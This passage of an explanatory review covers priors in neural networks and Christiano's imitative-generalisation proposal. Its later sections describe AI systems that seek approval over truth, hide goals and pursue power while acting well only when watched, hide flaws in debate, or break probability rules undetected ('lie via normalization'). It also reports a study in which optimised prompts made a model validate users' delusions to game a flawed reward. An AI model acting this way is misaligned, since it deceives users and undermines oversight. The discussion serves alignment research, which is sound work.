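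Sam and colleagues build such a prior by multiplying the usual Gaussian by exp(−φ²/2τ²) for each unlabelled case, where a smaller τ makes the rule stricter. They approximate the result with a simpler distribution, so a program can later draw as many networks as it needs without calculating φ again. They measured violations in networks drawn straight from the prior and again after training on labelled data:

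| Rule | Standard prior, before training | Rule-based prior, before training | Standard prior, after training | Rule-based prior, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat certain intensive-care patients | 0.287 | 0.0006 | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| A pendulum with friction never gains energy | 134 | 0.0 | 0.032 | 0.0025 |
| Ignore the background of an image | 0.262 | 0.019 | 1.06 | 0.44 |

In the intensive-care task, the rule-based prior encoded the rules almost perfectly but made no measurable difference after training. Networks with and without this prior ranked patients by their need for treatment equally well. The labelled data evidently determined what the network predicted for these patients. Sam and colleagues note that this rule overlaps with what the network already learns from the labels. In the pendulum task, the rule-based prior still cut violations by a factor of about 13 after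 training on 18,000 labelled examples, although it did not make the predictions more accurate.

The image task was the only one of the three where the prior clearly improved predictions. The images were handwritten digits with a background patch that was associated with different digits in training and in testing. A network cannot learn about this kind of distribution shift from the training data. Using a prior that the background is irrelevant raised accuracy slightly, from 76.4% to 78.2%.

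An analyst needs to measure rule violations both before and after training to tell whether the intensive-care prior failed to encode the rules or the data overrode them. Neither measurement shows whether the rules themselves are right. Yang and colleagues warn that an expert could specify a rule wrongly or even maliciously, and suggest publishing the rules so that others can review them.

A rule can also have effects its author did not foresee. Yang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the verdicts of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had found COMPAS biased against African Americans. The standard network classed 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of the others as high risk. The team then imposed a rule that each prediction should match whether the defendant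 had actually reoffended within two years, and the figures became 33.5% and 30.6%. The prior overrode data that contradicted it, but almost all of the narrowing in the gap came from classing more of the other defendants as high risk.

### Training on a theory before real data

Experts sometimes know a subject well enough to write a working model of it. A program can use this model to generate unlimited simulated data, and the network can train on that data before it trains on scarce real data. A learned prior also comes from earlier training, but on real data rather than a model's predictions.

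Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used this approach to predict what share of people would choose one gamble over another. Their theory was BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's expected value with four common biases, such as a tendency to assume the worst outcome. They generated about 100,000 gambling problems, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to reproduce the predictions. They then trained the network further on real choices, changing the weights in very small steps to avoid erasing what it had learnt from BEAST.

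The real data came from a 2015 forecasting competition with only 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. A network trained on the real data alone had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST itself. Training the network on BEAST's predictions first, and then on the real data, reduced its error to 7.3 points. The best earlier method, which combined BEAST with machine learning, had an error of 8.4 points.

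Because 30 problems make a weak test, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems and varied how many of the problems the network could use. With 1% of the training set, about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 points with the BEAST training and 20 without it. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, the error was 9.7 points either way. BEAST still made training faster, but it no longer meaningfully improved the predictions. The comparison may even overstate BEAST's benefit, because the team drew the new problems from the set on which the network had already learnt BEAST's predictions.

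*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) applied a related method to formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The human-written prior builds rules at random from a small set of operations and gives shorter rules higher probability. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had already built a Bayesian learner with a prior of this kind. The learner could often find the right rule from ten or fewer strings, but could take up to seven days to learn one language.

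McCoy and Griffiths wanted a neural network to learn as efficiently. They repeatedly drew a language L from the prior, trained a copy of the network briefly on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights, θ, to reduce the average over languages of

E_L(θ_L),

where θ_L is the set of weights that the copy reaches when it starts from θ, and E_L is its error on the test strings. This procedure, called meta-learning, searches for starting weights from which the network can learn any language in the family quickly.

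The team tested the meta-trained network on 56 languages kept out of the meta-learning. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well. The meta-trained network came close to the Bayesian learner's efficiency and never took more than two and a half minutes. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of English spoken by parents to their children, a task far beyond the Bayesian learner, and it handled nested phrases better than an ordinary network. The method worked less well on transformers, the kind of network used in today's large language models.

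### Does the network acquire the intended prior?

A network that learns faster after practising on samples from a prior has not necessarily acquired that prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They built 5,000 languages spread evenly from simple to complex, then had some networks practise on mostly simple languages and others on mostly complex ones. If the networks had learned the preference in their practice data, the group given mostly complex languages should have generalised worse. But both groups did about equally well on nine test languages, and far better than networks without meta-learning.

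More surprisingly, practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000 if that language required something like counting. One such language consists of strings of As, then Bs, then Cs, in equal numbers. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a reusable counting mechanism rather than a preference for simple rules. As evidence, they report that the same practice did not help another type of network, which earlier research had found unable to count in this way. They did not look for the counter inside the networks, so the mechanism is an inference. The finding that the balance of simple and complex languages made no difference does not depend on that inference.

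*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the result of meta-learning a prior. It argues that meta-learning supplies a single starting point instead of a distribution over hypotheses, and that the later training minimises error on the data with no prior in the formula. McCoy and Griffiths had limited that training to between 6 and 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorised its training strings, and its predictions for new strings got worse.

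One reply is that brief training from a good starting point works like a prior, because it favours hypotheses close to the start. Erin Grant and colleagues proved a version of this in 2018, but Well and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a much simpler model than this one. A starting point also differs from a prior in practice, because it loses influence whenever training continues, even on the same data, while a prior loses influence only when more data arrive. As a possible remedy, Bourgin and colleagues suggest penalising the squared distance between the current weights and the starting ones. That would be a genuine Gaussian prior centred on the weights learnt from the theory, although the distance between two sets of weights may be a poor guide to how differently the networks behave.

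The original test also made the failure hard to see, because it covered only each language's 25 most frequent strings. Well and colleagues examined the language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original test. It correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but it ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian learner finds the rule itself, so it is right at every length.

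The test covered only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths released. That network handled strings with up to 38 As after seeing at most 16, which is real generalisation. But strings with more than 38 As occur about once in five million draws from this language, so a test on typical strings would almost never include one. To find out whether a network has acquired a human-written prior, the analyst has to compare it with the original model on cases that are rare in the training data.

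### Priors over hypotheses in ordinary language

The hypotheses in all of these examples are settings of a network's weights, which people cannot read. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), by Kevin Ellis, uses hypotheses written in ordinary language instead. A language model proposes them, and the system weights each one by its prior and likelihood. Ellis estimates the prior from people's judgements, and reports that the system can then predict human judgements in learning problems about numbers and sets.

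Judgements can reveal a prior, as an invented example shows. Someone sees the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn at random from an unknown set of numbers up to 100. One hypothesis is "powers of two from 2 to 64", which covers six numbers and gives the data a probability of (1/6)^4. Another is "powers of two from 2 to 64, except 32", which covers five and gives them a probability of (1/5)^4. The data are therefore about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis. With equal priors and no other hypotheses, the probability that 32 belongs to the set would be only 33%.

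Suppose people put the probability at 95%, or 19 to 1. To reproduce their answer, the prior ratio in favour of the first hypothesis must be about 19 × 2.1, or 39 to 1. Nobody had to state that ratio or even think about the two sentences. The fitted prior accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 95% here, but only because the analyst chose it to match people's answer. A fair measure of what it adds would compare how well the fitted prior and a default prior predict judgements that the analyst had kept out of the fitting.

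People cannot judge every possible sentence, so an analyst can describe each sentence with numerical features, such as its length, and fit a weight for each feature to the judgements collected. The prior can then score sentences that no participant has considered, although its scores may be poor for sentences unlike the ones participants did consider.

Training is less able to erase the prior in this approach, because each calculation explicitly includes it. However, the system can only weigh the sentences that the language model proposes as hypotheses. If the right hypothesis isn't on the list, it gets no probability, however plausible people would have found it. If every hypothesis on the list fits the data badly, the right one may be missing.

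A prior fitted to human judgements also reproduces human mistakes. This helps when the aim is to predict what people will conclude, as it was for Ellis, but not when the aim is to predict the world. In that case, the analyst would have to score the prior on real outcomes instead of people's answers. People can at least read the hypotheses with the most weight and object to any they find absurd. Imitative generalisation also relies on people being able to do this when it searches for background claims.

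## How could people supply the prior for a system that has learnt from more data than they can read?

People can read a hypothesis about four numbers and say whether it is absurd, but nobody can read all of the billions of examples used to train a large neural network, let alone write down everything the network might learn from them. Christiano proposed imitative generalisation in 2020 as a way for people to supply the prior anyway. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version, based on Barnes's work with Christiano at OpenAI. Their main concern was safety, because Christiano thought a network's implicit prior could make an advanced AI system dangerous.

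### Why an implicit prior could be a safety problem

Christiano's argument starts with questions whose answers people can't check. A model trained to predict what Alice will say next may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking, because this improves its predictions. Its developers can check the predictions, but they can't check its answer to "Is Alice happy?" They can only train it on questions they can answer, and hope it answers the others truthfully too.

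At least two policies would do well in this training. The model could report what its internal representation implies about Alice, or it could work out which answer will look best to its trainers and give that answer. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical account of the proposal, Christiano thinks the model may find the second policy much simpler. The second policy relies only on things that developers can check, such as which answers they approve of, so ordinary training already teaches the model to predict them. To report on Alice's thoughts, the model would also need a way to translate its internal representation into words.

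If the two policies fit the training data equally well, the prior ratio decides between them, and a prior that favours simple functions may favour the pleasing answers. Barnes pointed out in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get five wrong. A truthful policy gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer, while an approval-seeking policy gives 0.99 to whatever answer people recorded. The policies do equally well on 995 questions, but on the other five the likelihood of the approval-seeking policy is higher by a factor of 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, provided the model can predict which questions people will get wrong.

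Christiano's second concern is that a network with a poor prior may do well in training by learning a better one. He illustrates this with a programming language in which programmers have to repeat every character ten times. A program of 1,000 characters would take 10,000. But if an interpreter for a sensible language takes 200 characters, or 2,000 with the repetition, the programmer can write the interpreter first and then the program in the sensible language, for a total of 3,000. A prior that favours short programs would therefore favour the version with the interpreter. In a neural network, the counterpart of the interpreter could be a learned process that reasons about the world to predict it. Such a process might have some unrelated goal, and predict accurately only while accuracy served that goal.

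Both concerns rest on an informal notion of simplicity. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues show that small networks favour simple functions, but not that pleasing answers are simpler than true ones in a large model. But Christiano also noted that an approval-seeking model often has to work out the truth and then decide what to say about it, which takes more computation than reporting the truth. A prior that favoured less computation might therefore favour honesty. He thought it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

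### The procedure step by step

With few enough labelled examples, D, the solution would be easy. Someone could study them, learn what they had to teach, and label the new cases, D′. If there were too many new cases, that person could label a random sample, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. But nobody can study billions of examples. Imitative generalisation therefore searches for Z, a body of background claims that contains the lessons of D in a form people can use. It has five steps:

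1. People rate how plausible different versions of Z are, without looking at D. A model learns to imitate their ratings.
2. People look at single examples from D together with a version of Z. They take Z as true and judge how probable the recorded label is. A second model learns to imitate these judgements.
3. A program uses the two models to search for the version of Z with the highest score, which is log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z). The sum covers every example x in D and its label y. As the search reaches new kinds of Z, people judge some of those too, and the developers retrain both models.
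4. People use the winning version, Z*, to label a random sample of D′.
5. A final model learns to imitate those labels, and then labels the rest of D′.

The score is the logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule, which is all that a comparison between versions of Z requires. No individual has to learn from all of D, because each judgement concerns either a version of Z or one example. (Barnes expects that people would in fact compare pairs of options, since they would find it hard to state probabilities directly.)

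The procedure uses networks in several places, but each network only handles the kind of case it was trained on. The distribution shifts from D to D′, and people handle that shift themselves by applying Z* to the new cases.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on Barnes's post how imitative generalisation differs from training a system to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force such explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalisation, Z only scores well if people who rely on it predict the data well, so it can't be an explanation added after the predictions are made.

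Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example that each infected person infects between two and three others, which complicates the score. Suppose Z says that a coin is equally likely to land heads nine times in ten or one time in ten, and ten tosses then produce five heads. Someone who judges each toss in isolation gives every result a probability of 0.5, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Under either bias, though, its probability is only about 1 in 170,000. To reach the correct posterior, the procedure would have to average the log-likelihoods under the two biases and replace log Prior(Z) with a penalty for how far Z departs from the prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the concrete descriptions of the scheme all seem to amount to finding the single most probable Z.

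### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, the task is to label photographs of dogs by breed. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds, and no guidebook exists. Every husky in D is on snow, while some huskies in D′ are on grass. Z is a set of written instructions for labelling.

Suppose that D contains 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of huskies, and that no other breed appears on snow. Two versions of Z differ only in their instruction for huskies. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other tells labellers to choose "husky" if the lower half of the picture is mostly white. With either version, labellers give the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on every photograph. They consider the first version a 1 in 1,000 guess before seeing any data, and the second a 1 in 10 million guess. With these invented figures, the scores in natural logarithms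 are:

| | Wolf-like dog | White lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −6.9 | −16.1 |
| Log-likelihood of D | −105.4 | −105.4 |
| Total score | −112.3 | −121.5 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The data fit both versions equally well, so the prior ratio of 10,000 to 1 determines the choice between them. A network trained directly on D might well have learnt the rule about white pixels, since Barnes sees no reason for its implicit prior to favour the sensible description.

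Ngo objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. Barnes answered that scientists need priors too, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. She added that people may only have to say whether a change makes Z more or less plausible, and that a judge who trusted the network's prior more could adopt it. The labellers in the husky example also don't need precise priors, because when the likelihoods are tied, a prior ratio of 100 would lead to the same winner as a ratio of a million.

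The tie matters a great deal, however. Snow is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf, so on husky photographs labellers might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 with the snow rule and 0.9 with the description. Each husky photograph would then add ln(0.99/0.9), or about 0.095, to the snow rule's score relative to the description's. After 97 of them, the snow rule would be ahead despite the prior. A third version of Z could do better than both by giving the description and adding that the huskies in D all happen to be on snow. Labellers could then use both clues on D and would know not to rely on snow in D′. The prior can favour this version only if the search finds it.

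### Judges with AI assistance

If Z is a few pages long, the final model can do no better than people who have read those pages. It would probably do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D, and perhaps far worse than a network trained on D directly. Christiano therefore suggested that Z could be as large as a library and be used by an amplified judge, a person who answers with the help of AI systems.

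Iterated amplification is one way to provide that help. A person deciding where to go on holiday might split the question into smaller ones about climate, the price of flights and whether their passport is ready. A model learns to imitate people answering the small questions. People then use the model to help them answer larger questions, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Repeating the cycle should produce models that can handle questions no person could answer alone.

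Another option is debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person judges. If one proposes a travel destination, the other might object that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that a faster passport service costs less than the flight to the other destination. The judge only has to follow the disputed line of argument. In imitative generalisation, the debaters would argue about what to predict for a new case if everything in Z were true, and would cite only the relevant passages. It would be harder to judge how plausible a whole library is, since any passage might contain a mistake.

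Such help depends on the debaters raising the right objections and on the judge not falling for bad arguments. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect anyone to be able to give strong assurances about this. She had studied debates on physics problems between people who knew physics, with judges who knew little about it. Her team became convinced that a debater could hide a flaw in a long argument so well that the other side could not find it. She called the evidence for this "not very solid" and hoped others would test the claim.

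### What form could Z take?

Barnes says the core difficulty is choosing a form for Z. The form must let Z hold everything a network could learn from D, let a program search for Z efficiently, and let people understand it.

Ordinary text is the easiest format for people to understand. But a program can't improve text by gradient descent, as it can a network's weights, and some knowledge is very hard to put into words. A written account of everything a network has learnt about images would be enormous. When people label dogs, their good eyesight can make up for gaps in the text, but Barnes doubts that text could teach them to predict how proteins fold.

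For texts too long to write out, Christiano suggested using another model that could supply any word of Z on request, even the millionth. He preferred a version in which the model explains a complicated idea in terms of slightly simpler ones, and so on, until a person can read the result. A program could then search over a short code that controls the model's output instead of over the text itself. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano had moved away from this idea about a year later. He had come to think that Z would need to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise have trained directly.

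The third option is a neural network with written annotations. One annotation might be "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears", and another "the final neuron detects huskies". The program adjusts the weights and annotations together, so that people find the combination plausible and can use it to predict the labels in D. Barnes compares this with helping a blind person to label photographs. If Z were only text, it would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on pixels. With annotated weights, the person could run the network and use its detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats.

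The annotations could be wrong without making predictions on D any worse, for example if the program labelled a snow detector "husky detector". Barnes hopes the prior would catch such errors, because people would find it implausible that a husky detector took its input from a snow detector and ignored ears, coat and tail. They can only notice this if they understand the network well enough. Understanding the network is also the central problem of "microscope AI", Chris Olah's proposal that people study what a trained network has learnt and use the knowledge themselves, without running the network to make decisions. Geoffrey Irving, who originated the debate proposal, thinks annotated weights or something like them are the likely endpoint. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then become a version of microscope AI.

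All three forms compete with a very short Z, "copy the output of this neural network", which fits the data as well as the network does but brings back the implicit prior that the scheme was meant to replace. Barnes told Filan that the human prior would have to count against this version. The penalty would have to be very large. If the network gives the right labels a probability of 0.99 and people with a readable Z manage 0.9, the network's log-likelihood is about 95,000 nats higher after a million examples. To outweigh that, people would have to favour the readable Z by a prior ratio with more than 41,000 digits. So either the readable Z has to predict almost as well as the network, or the developers have to ban opaque versions and accept worse predictions.

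That is the problem of competitiveness, and it is closely tied to the difficulty of the search. Few people will use a scheme that costs far more than ordinary training or predicts much less well. Christiano suggested having people propose new versions of Z, training a model to imitate how they explore, and letting it guide the search. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve concrete engineering problems of this kind unless a solution turned out to be impossible. Barnes was more reserved, calling the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and telling Filan that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work".

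### Rare failures and hidden goals

Even if the search succeeded, the final model would still be a neural network with an implicit prior. Because it is trained on a random sample of D′, its average performance on the sample is a good guide to its average on the rest. But a model that performs well on average can still, on rare occasions, give a catastrophic answer. Suppose the probability of this is 1 in 100,000 for each answer. If training covers 10,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that none of them is catastrophic. If the model then answers 100,000 questions in use, there is a 63% chance that it gives at least one catastrophic answer.

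Christiano accepted this when a commenter put a similar case to him, but replied that the scheme replaces one problem with a more manageable one. Without Z*, developers might not know which answers are right, so no amount of testing could help. With it, people can tell good answers from bad ones, and developers can search for inputs that make the model fail. This is reasonable, but it relies on the search finding the dangerous inputs.

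A more worrying possibility is that a model imitates people only while it is being watched. Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in his alignment research newsletter, wrote that training gives a model an incentive to generalise as people do but does not guarantee that it will. The model might pursue power and give human-like answers only while they serve that aim. Developers could keep asking people to label random samples of live cases, but this would not stop the model from acting harmfully once, on a case nobody had sampled. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real cases never match the training data perfectly, since a model might be able to tell that time had passed or that developers could no longer modify it. It finds no strong argument that the scheme removes this risk.

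Imitative generalisation therefore addresses Christiano's first concern better than his second. An approval-seeking model does no harm in the final step if it gives the answers that well-informed people would give after using Z*, because the developers want those answers. A model with a hidden goal remains a problem, because a better Z does not change how the final network acquired its goals.

### Does it improve safety or only capability?

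In another comment on Barnes's post, Lukas Finnveden asked whether the scheme makes AI systems any safer than amplification or debate alone would. Judges would probably need one of those methods anyway to use a large Z. Without Z, the AI systems could still look things up in D when needed. Finnveden suspected that Z would make the systems more competitive but not better aligned.

Barnes answered that the two can't be separated so neatly, because developers can usually trade one for the other. Her interview with Filan includes a case where this matters, in which two debaters disagree about whether students should approach a physics problem through energy or through forces. Neither has a logical argument, only experience of which approach has worked better on many past problems. Without Z, the judge could check all of those problems, but this would be very slow and would have to be repeated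 the next time such a question came up. Refusing to rely on the answer would make the system less useful, and trusting it without checking would be unsafe. With Z, a single pass through the data would settle which approach works better for which problems, and later debates could cite the result.

On this account, the scheme lets people get trustworthy answers to more questions with a reasonable amount of computation. Barnes thought debate alone would need a ridiculous amount of computation to answer the same questions. The scheme improves safety if developers would otherwise have trusted unchecked answers, and capability if they would have gone without answers. Both benefits require a judge who can tell a sound Z from a merely convincing one.

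### Experiments with readable prompts

Some recent work tests part of the idea. Ellis's system searches for hypotheses in ordinary language and weights them by a prior fitted to people's judgements, although on small problems. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, searched for readable instructions that improve a language model's performance without changing its weights. In June 2026 a commenter on the post announcing the paper noted "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no empirical work on that proposal.

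Biddulph and colleagues used a method called GEPA. One language model, the executor, follows a set of instructions on many training examples, and a reward function scores its answers. A second model, the optimiser, uses the examples, answers and scores to write improved instructions. The program keeps the best instructions and repeats the cycle. The executor's weights never change, so any improvement must come from the instructions.

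The researchers built flaws into the reward functions to see whether the instructions would reveal strategies that exploited those flaws. In the first task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the executor earned reward for following the hint. In the second, it earned reward for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if records of past conversations showed that the user trusted AI advice uncritically. In the third, it built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work, and it earned more reward by not admitting mistakes.

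A clear majority of the optimised instructions that led to frequent exploitation of the reward described the strategy for doing so. In the task about delusions, one set told the executor to classify each user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer", then debunk the suspicions of Skeptics and validate those of Believers. The team also trained models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. At similar rates of exploitation, these models mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. The team then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions, which generally lowered the flawed reward and improved performance on what the researchers wanted.

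This gives some hope that a search can produce text that people can inspect and correct. The method was not fully competitive, though, because in two of the three tasks no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may reflect strategies that are hard to put into words, although Biddulph and colleagues think that better methods could narrow it.

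In GEPA, however, a language model applies the instructions, whereas in imitative generalisation people do, or models trained to imitate them. This difference affected the results. In a few cases, the exploitation continued at a lower rate after the main description of it was removed. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor endorse users' delusions. A person reading a list of jargon would not conclude that they should endorse delusions. The executor did so because of associations it already had with those words, so its implicit prior still influenced its behaviour.

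For the same reason, the instructions may leave out what the executor already does unprompted. Even before optimisation, the executor in an early version of the word-chain task often skipped the self-criticism, so the instructions did not need to mention skipping it. The researchers had to strengthen the original request before they could study the behaviour.

GEPA's score also has no term for plausibility, and the clean-up happens only after the search. A test of imitative generalisation itself would need to use people's plausibility ratings during the search, and to include new cases that differ from the training data, as in the change from snow to grass.

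## Can a judge assign a probability to a body of claims too large to read?

Imitative generalisation needs people to say how plausible each version of Z is. If Z is the size of a library, a judge can only look at a few passages at a time, and has to derive one number for the whole from judgements about those passages.

### The probability that everything in Z is true

The prior of Z is the joint probability of its claims, which is the probability that they are all true. The probabilities a judge gives to the individual claims do not determine it. Suppose Z contains 1,000 claims and the judge gives each a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, so that learning whether some are true would not change the probabilities of the others, their joint probability is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If they are 1,000 paraphrases of one claim, it is close to 0.99. If the judge is certain that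 exactly ten of the claims are false but has no idea which ten, it is zero, even though each claim still has a probability of 0.99.

A difference this large could decide which Z the search chooses. The paraphrases are about 23,000 times as probable as the independent claims. In the husky example, the search rejected the rule about white pixels only because the prior favoured the sensible version by 10,000 to 1. If a judge mistook 1,000 paraphrases in the sensible version for independent claims, the search would choose the white-pixel rule instead.

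There is an exact formula for the joint probability of N claims:

p(Z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × … × p(z_N | z₁, …, z_{N−1}).

However, the last factor is the probability of one claim given all the others, so the judge would need the whole library in mind to estimate it.

### From huskies to tomatoes

*Learning the Smooth Prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses a problem that rules out the shortcut of grouping the claims by subject, judging each group, and multiplying the results as if the groups were independent. Irving had described the problem in a 2021 note.

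Irving's example starts with the claim that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The next claims change a word or two at a time: "large" becomes "big", and the husky is described as "closely related to wolves". After many more small changes, the list ends with the claim that tomatoes are usually red. If each claim has a probability of 0.9, any selection from the first four has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the claim about tomatoes lowers the joint probability to about 0.8, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies.

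Irving called this the interpolation problem. A neural network can represent sentences as points in a continuous space, so a program can move from one sentence to another in arbitrarily small steps. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that did this, in which the intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and often shared a topic with their neighbours. One sequence passed directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z asserted both, its prior would be zero, so Z may have to attach probabilities to its claims, which makes Z even harder to judge.

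A made-up example shows why grouping fails. In it, 1,000 claims form a line, and each has a probability of 0.99. If a claim is true, the next has a probability of 0.999, regardless of earlier claims. Neighbouring claims are then strongly correlated, while claims 50 places apart are almost independent. The probability that all the claims are true is 0.36. A judge who divides the line into groups of 100, treats each group as a single claim and multiplies the probabilities gets 0.90. Groups of ten give 0.37, which is nearly right, and groups of one give 0.00004. But the claims change gradually all along the line, so the judge has no reason to choose groups of ten.

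### Judging a few claims at a time

The judge could have found the right answer from pairs of neighbouring claims, because in this example each claim depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Irving hoped that something similar might hold more widely. He tentatively proposed an "n-way assumption", that p(Z) can be computed from judgements about at most n claims at a time, but did not say how. He noted that people already cope with complicated subjects by arguing from a few statements whose connections they can think through.

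Taken literally, the assumption is false, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with one roll of a fair four-sided die. Each claim below says that the result is one of two numbers:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The three claims | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Probability of each claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

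A roll of 1 makes all three claims true in the first set, but no roll makes all three true in the second. A judge who can consider only one or two claims at a time gives identical answers for both sets, so no formula can recover the joint probability from those answers.

Reading more claims at once does not remove the problem. For example, eleven claims might describe the tosses of ten fair coins. The first claim is that the first coin lands heads, the second is that the second coin does, and so on through the tenth. The eleventh is that the number of heads is even. Any ten of these claims have a joint probability of 1/1,024, and so do all eleven. If the eleventh claim is instead that the number of heads is odd, every group of ten or fewer keeps the same probability, but the eleven claims cannot all be true.

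Shah doubted that an approximate version would be safe. As AI systems become more capable, they can search more arguments, and they may find ones that work only because the assumption is false. He suggested raising n as the systems improve, or showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm. Irving replied that a false assumption can't always be exploited. For example, computers round off numbers, but for some calculations engineers can prove that the resulting error stays within a fixed bound, so even a very intelligent system could not find an input that exceeds it.

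A similar bound for p(Z) would let developers add a safety margin. The bound would have to exclude cases like the die, where the error in log p(Z) is infinite. Neither Irving nor Shah had a way to do that, and Irving also accepted that imitative generalisation might not work.

### Settling the number by debate

Shah had first suggested letting AI systems argue about p(Z) in front of a human judge. In his example, debater A says that p(Z) is 10^−30. A splits Z into halves and gives the first half a probability of 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, 10^−17. Debater B says that p(Z) is 10^−24, because the second half should have a probability of 10^−11. The debaters then split the second half, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. If Z had a million sentences, this would take only about 20 splits.

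The debate might end with the sentence "a husky is a type of dog". A says that its probability is 0.99 and that nothing else in Z materially changes it. Irving objected that the judge only ever assesses one or two statements, so a procedure that recovers p(Z) from those judgements seems to assume that pairs of statements are enough. Shah answered that the debate could continue, with the debaters quoting from the rest of Z as they would from any large reference work. He asked whether ordinary debate wouldn't also be impossible if this was. Irving thought not, since debate may work for some questions and not others. Neither could describe how the rest of such a debate would go.

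The die shows how much depends on A's last remark. Suppose the disputed claim is the third in either set. Its probability is 1/2, and stays 1/2 if the judge learns only that the first claim is true or only that the second is. If both are true, the third is certain in the first set and impossible in the second. A could therefore check the other claims in Z one at a time and truthfully report that none of them matters. To show that some matter together, B has to point to the right combination. With 999 other claims, there are about 500,000 pairs and about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten.

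A dishonest debater can also choose examples that suit a false conclusion. A debater who wants p(Z) to look small could present ten paraphrases of one claim as separate claims. If each has a probability of 0.9 and the judge multiplies them as if they were independent, the joint probability comes out at only 0.35.

### Lies that no single debate exposes

Probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives can't add up to more than one. Irving worried that a system could break this rule without being caught, a strategy he called "lie via normalization". He imagined a ring of related statements too long for any one debate to cover in full. The system gives a high probability to whichever part is under discussion, although these probabilities can't all be right.

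For instance, suppose that exactly one of 100 explanations is true and there is no reason to prefer any of them. Each should have a probability of 0.01, but the system gives 0.1 to whichever explanation comes up. In a debate that covers five of them, the probabilities add up to 0.5, which seems fine because it is below 1. The probabilities of all 100 would add up to 10, when they should add up to 1.

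Catching this requires estimating that total, the normalising constant. Irving thought a working version of imitative generalisation would have to do so, by sampling statements from around the whole ring and lowering the probabilities if the estimated total was too high. In the example, 20 explanations picked at random would reveal the problem. Sampling would work less well if the system exaggerated only a few probabilities out of millions. Irving had begun his note expecting the best version of imitative generalisation to turn into debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent and point out contradictions between their answers. But the sampling check persuaded him that imitative generalisation might add something to debate.

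Contradictions can also span different subjects. Irving borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. Irving did not vouch for the economics. A system could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself within either debate.

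Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed letting debaters use such cases. A debater could put another question to a copy of the opposing model that had not seen the current debate, then show the judge its answer. This would expose the contradiction about supply, because the judge would only have to compare two answers. Hubinger acknowledged that it would not help if the contradiction involved so many answers that no debater could summarise it for a person. His proposal therefore relies on an assumption much like Irving's, that a small amount of information is enough to reveal what is wrong with the whole.

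### Prover-estimator debate

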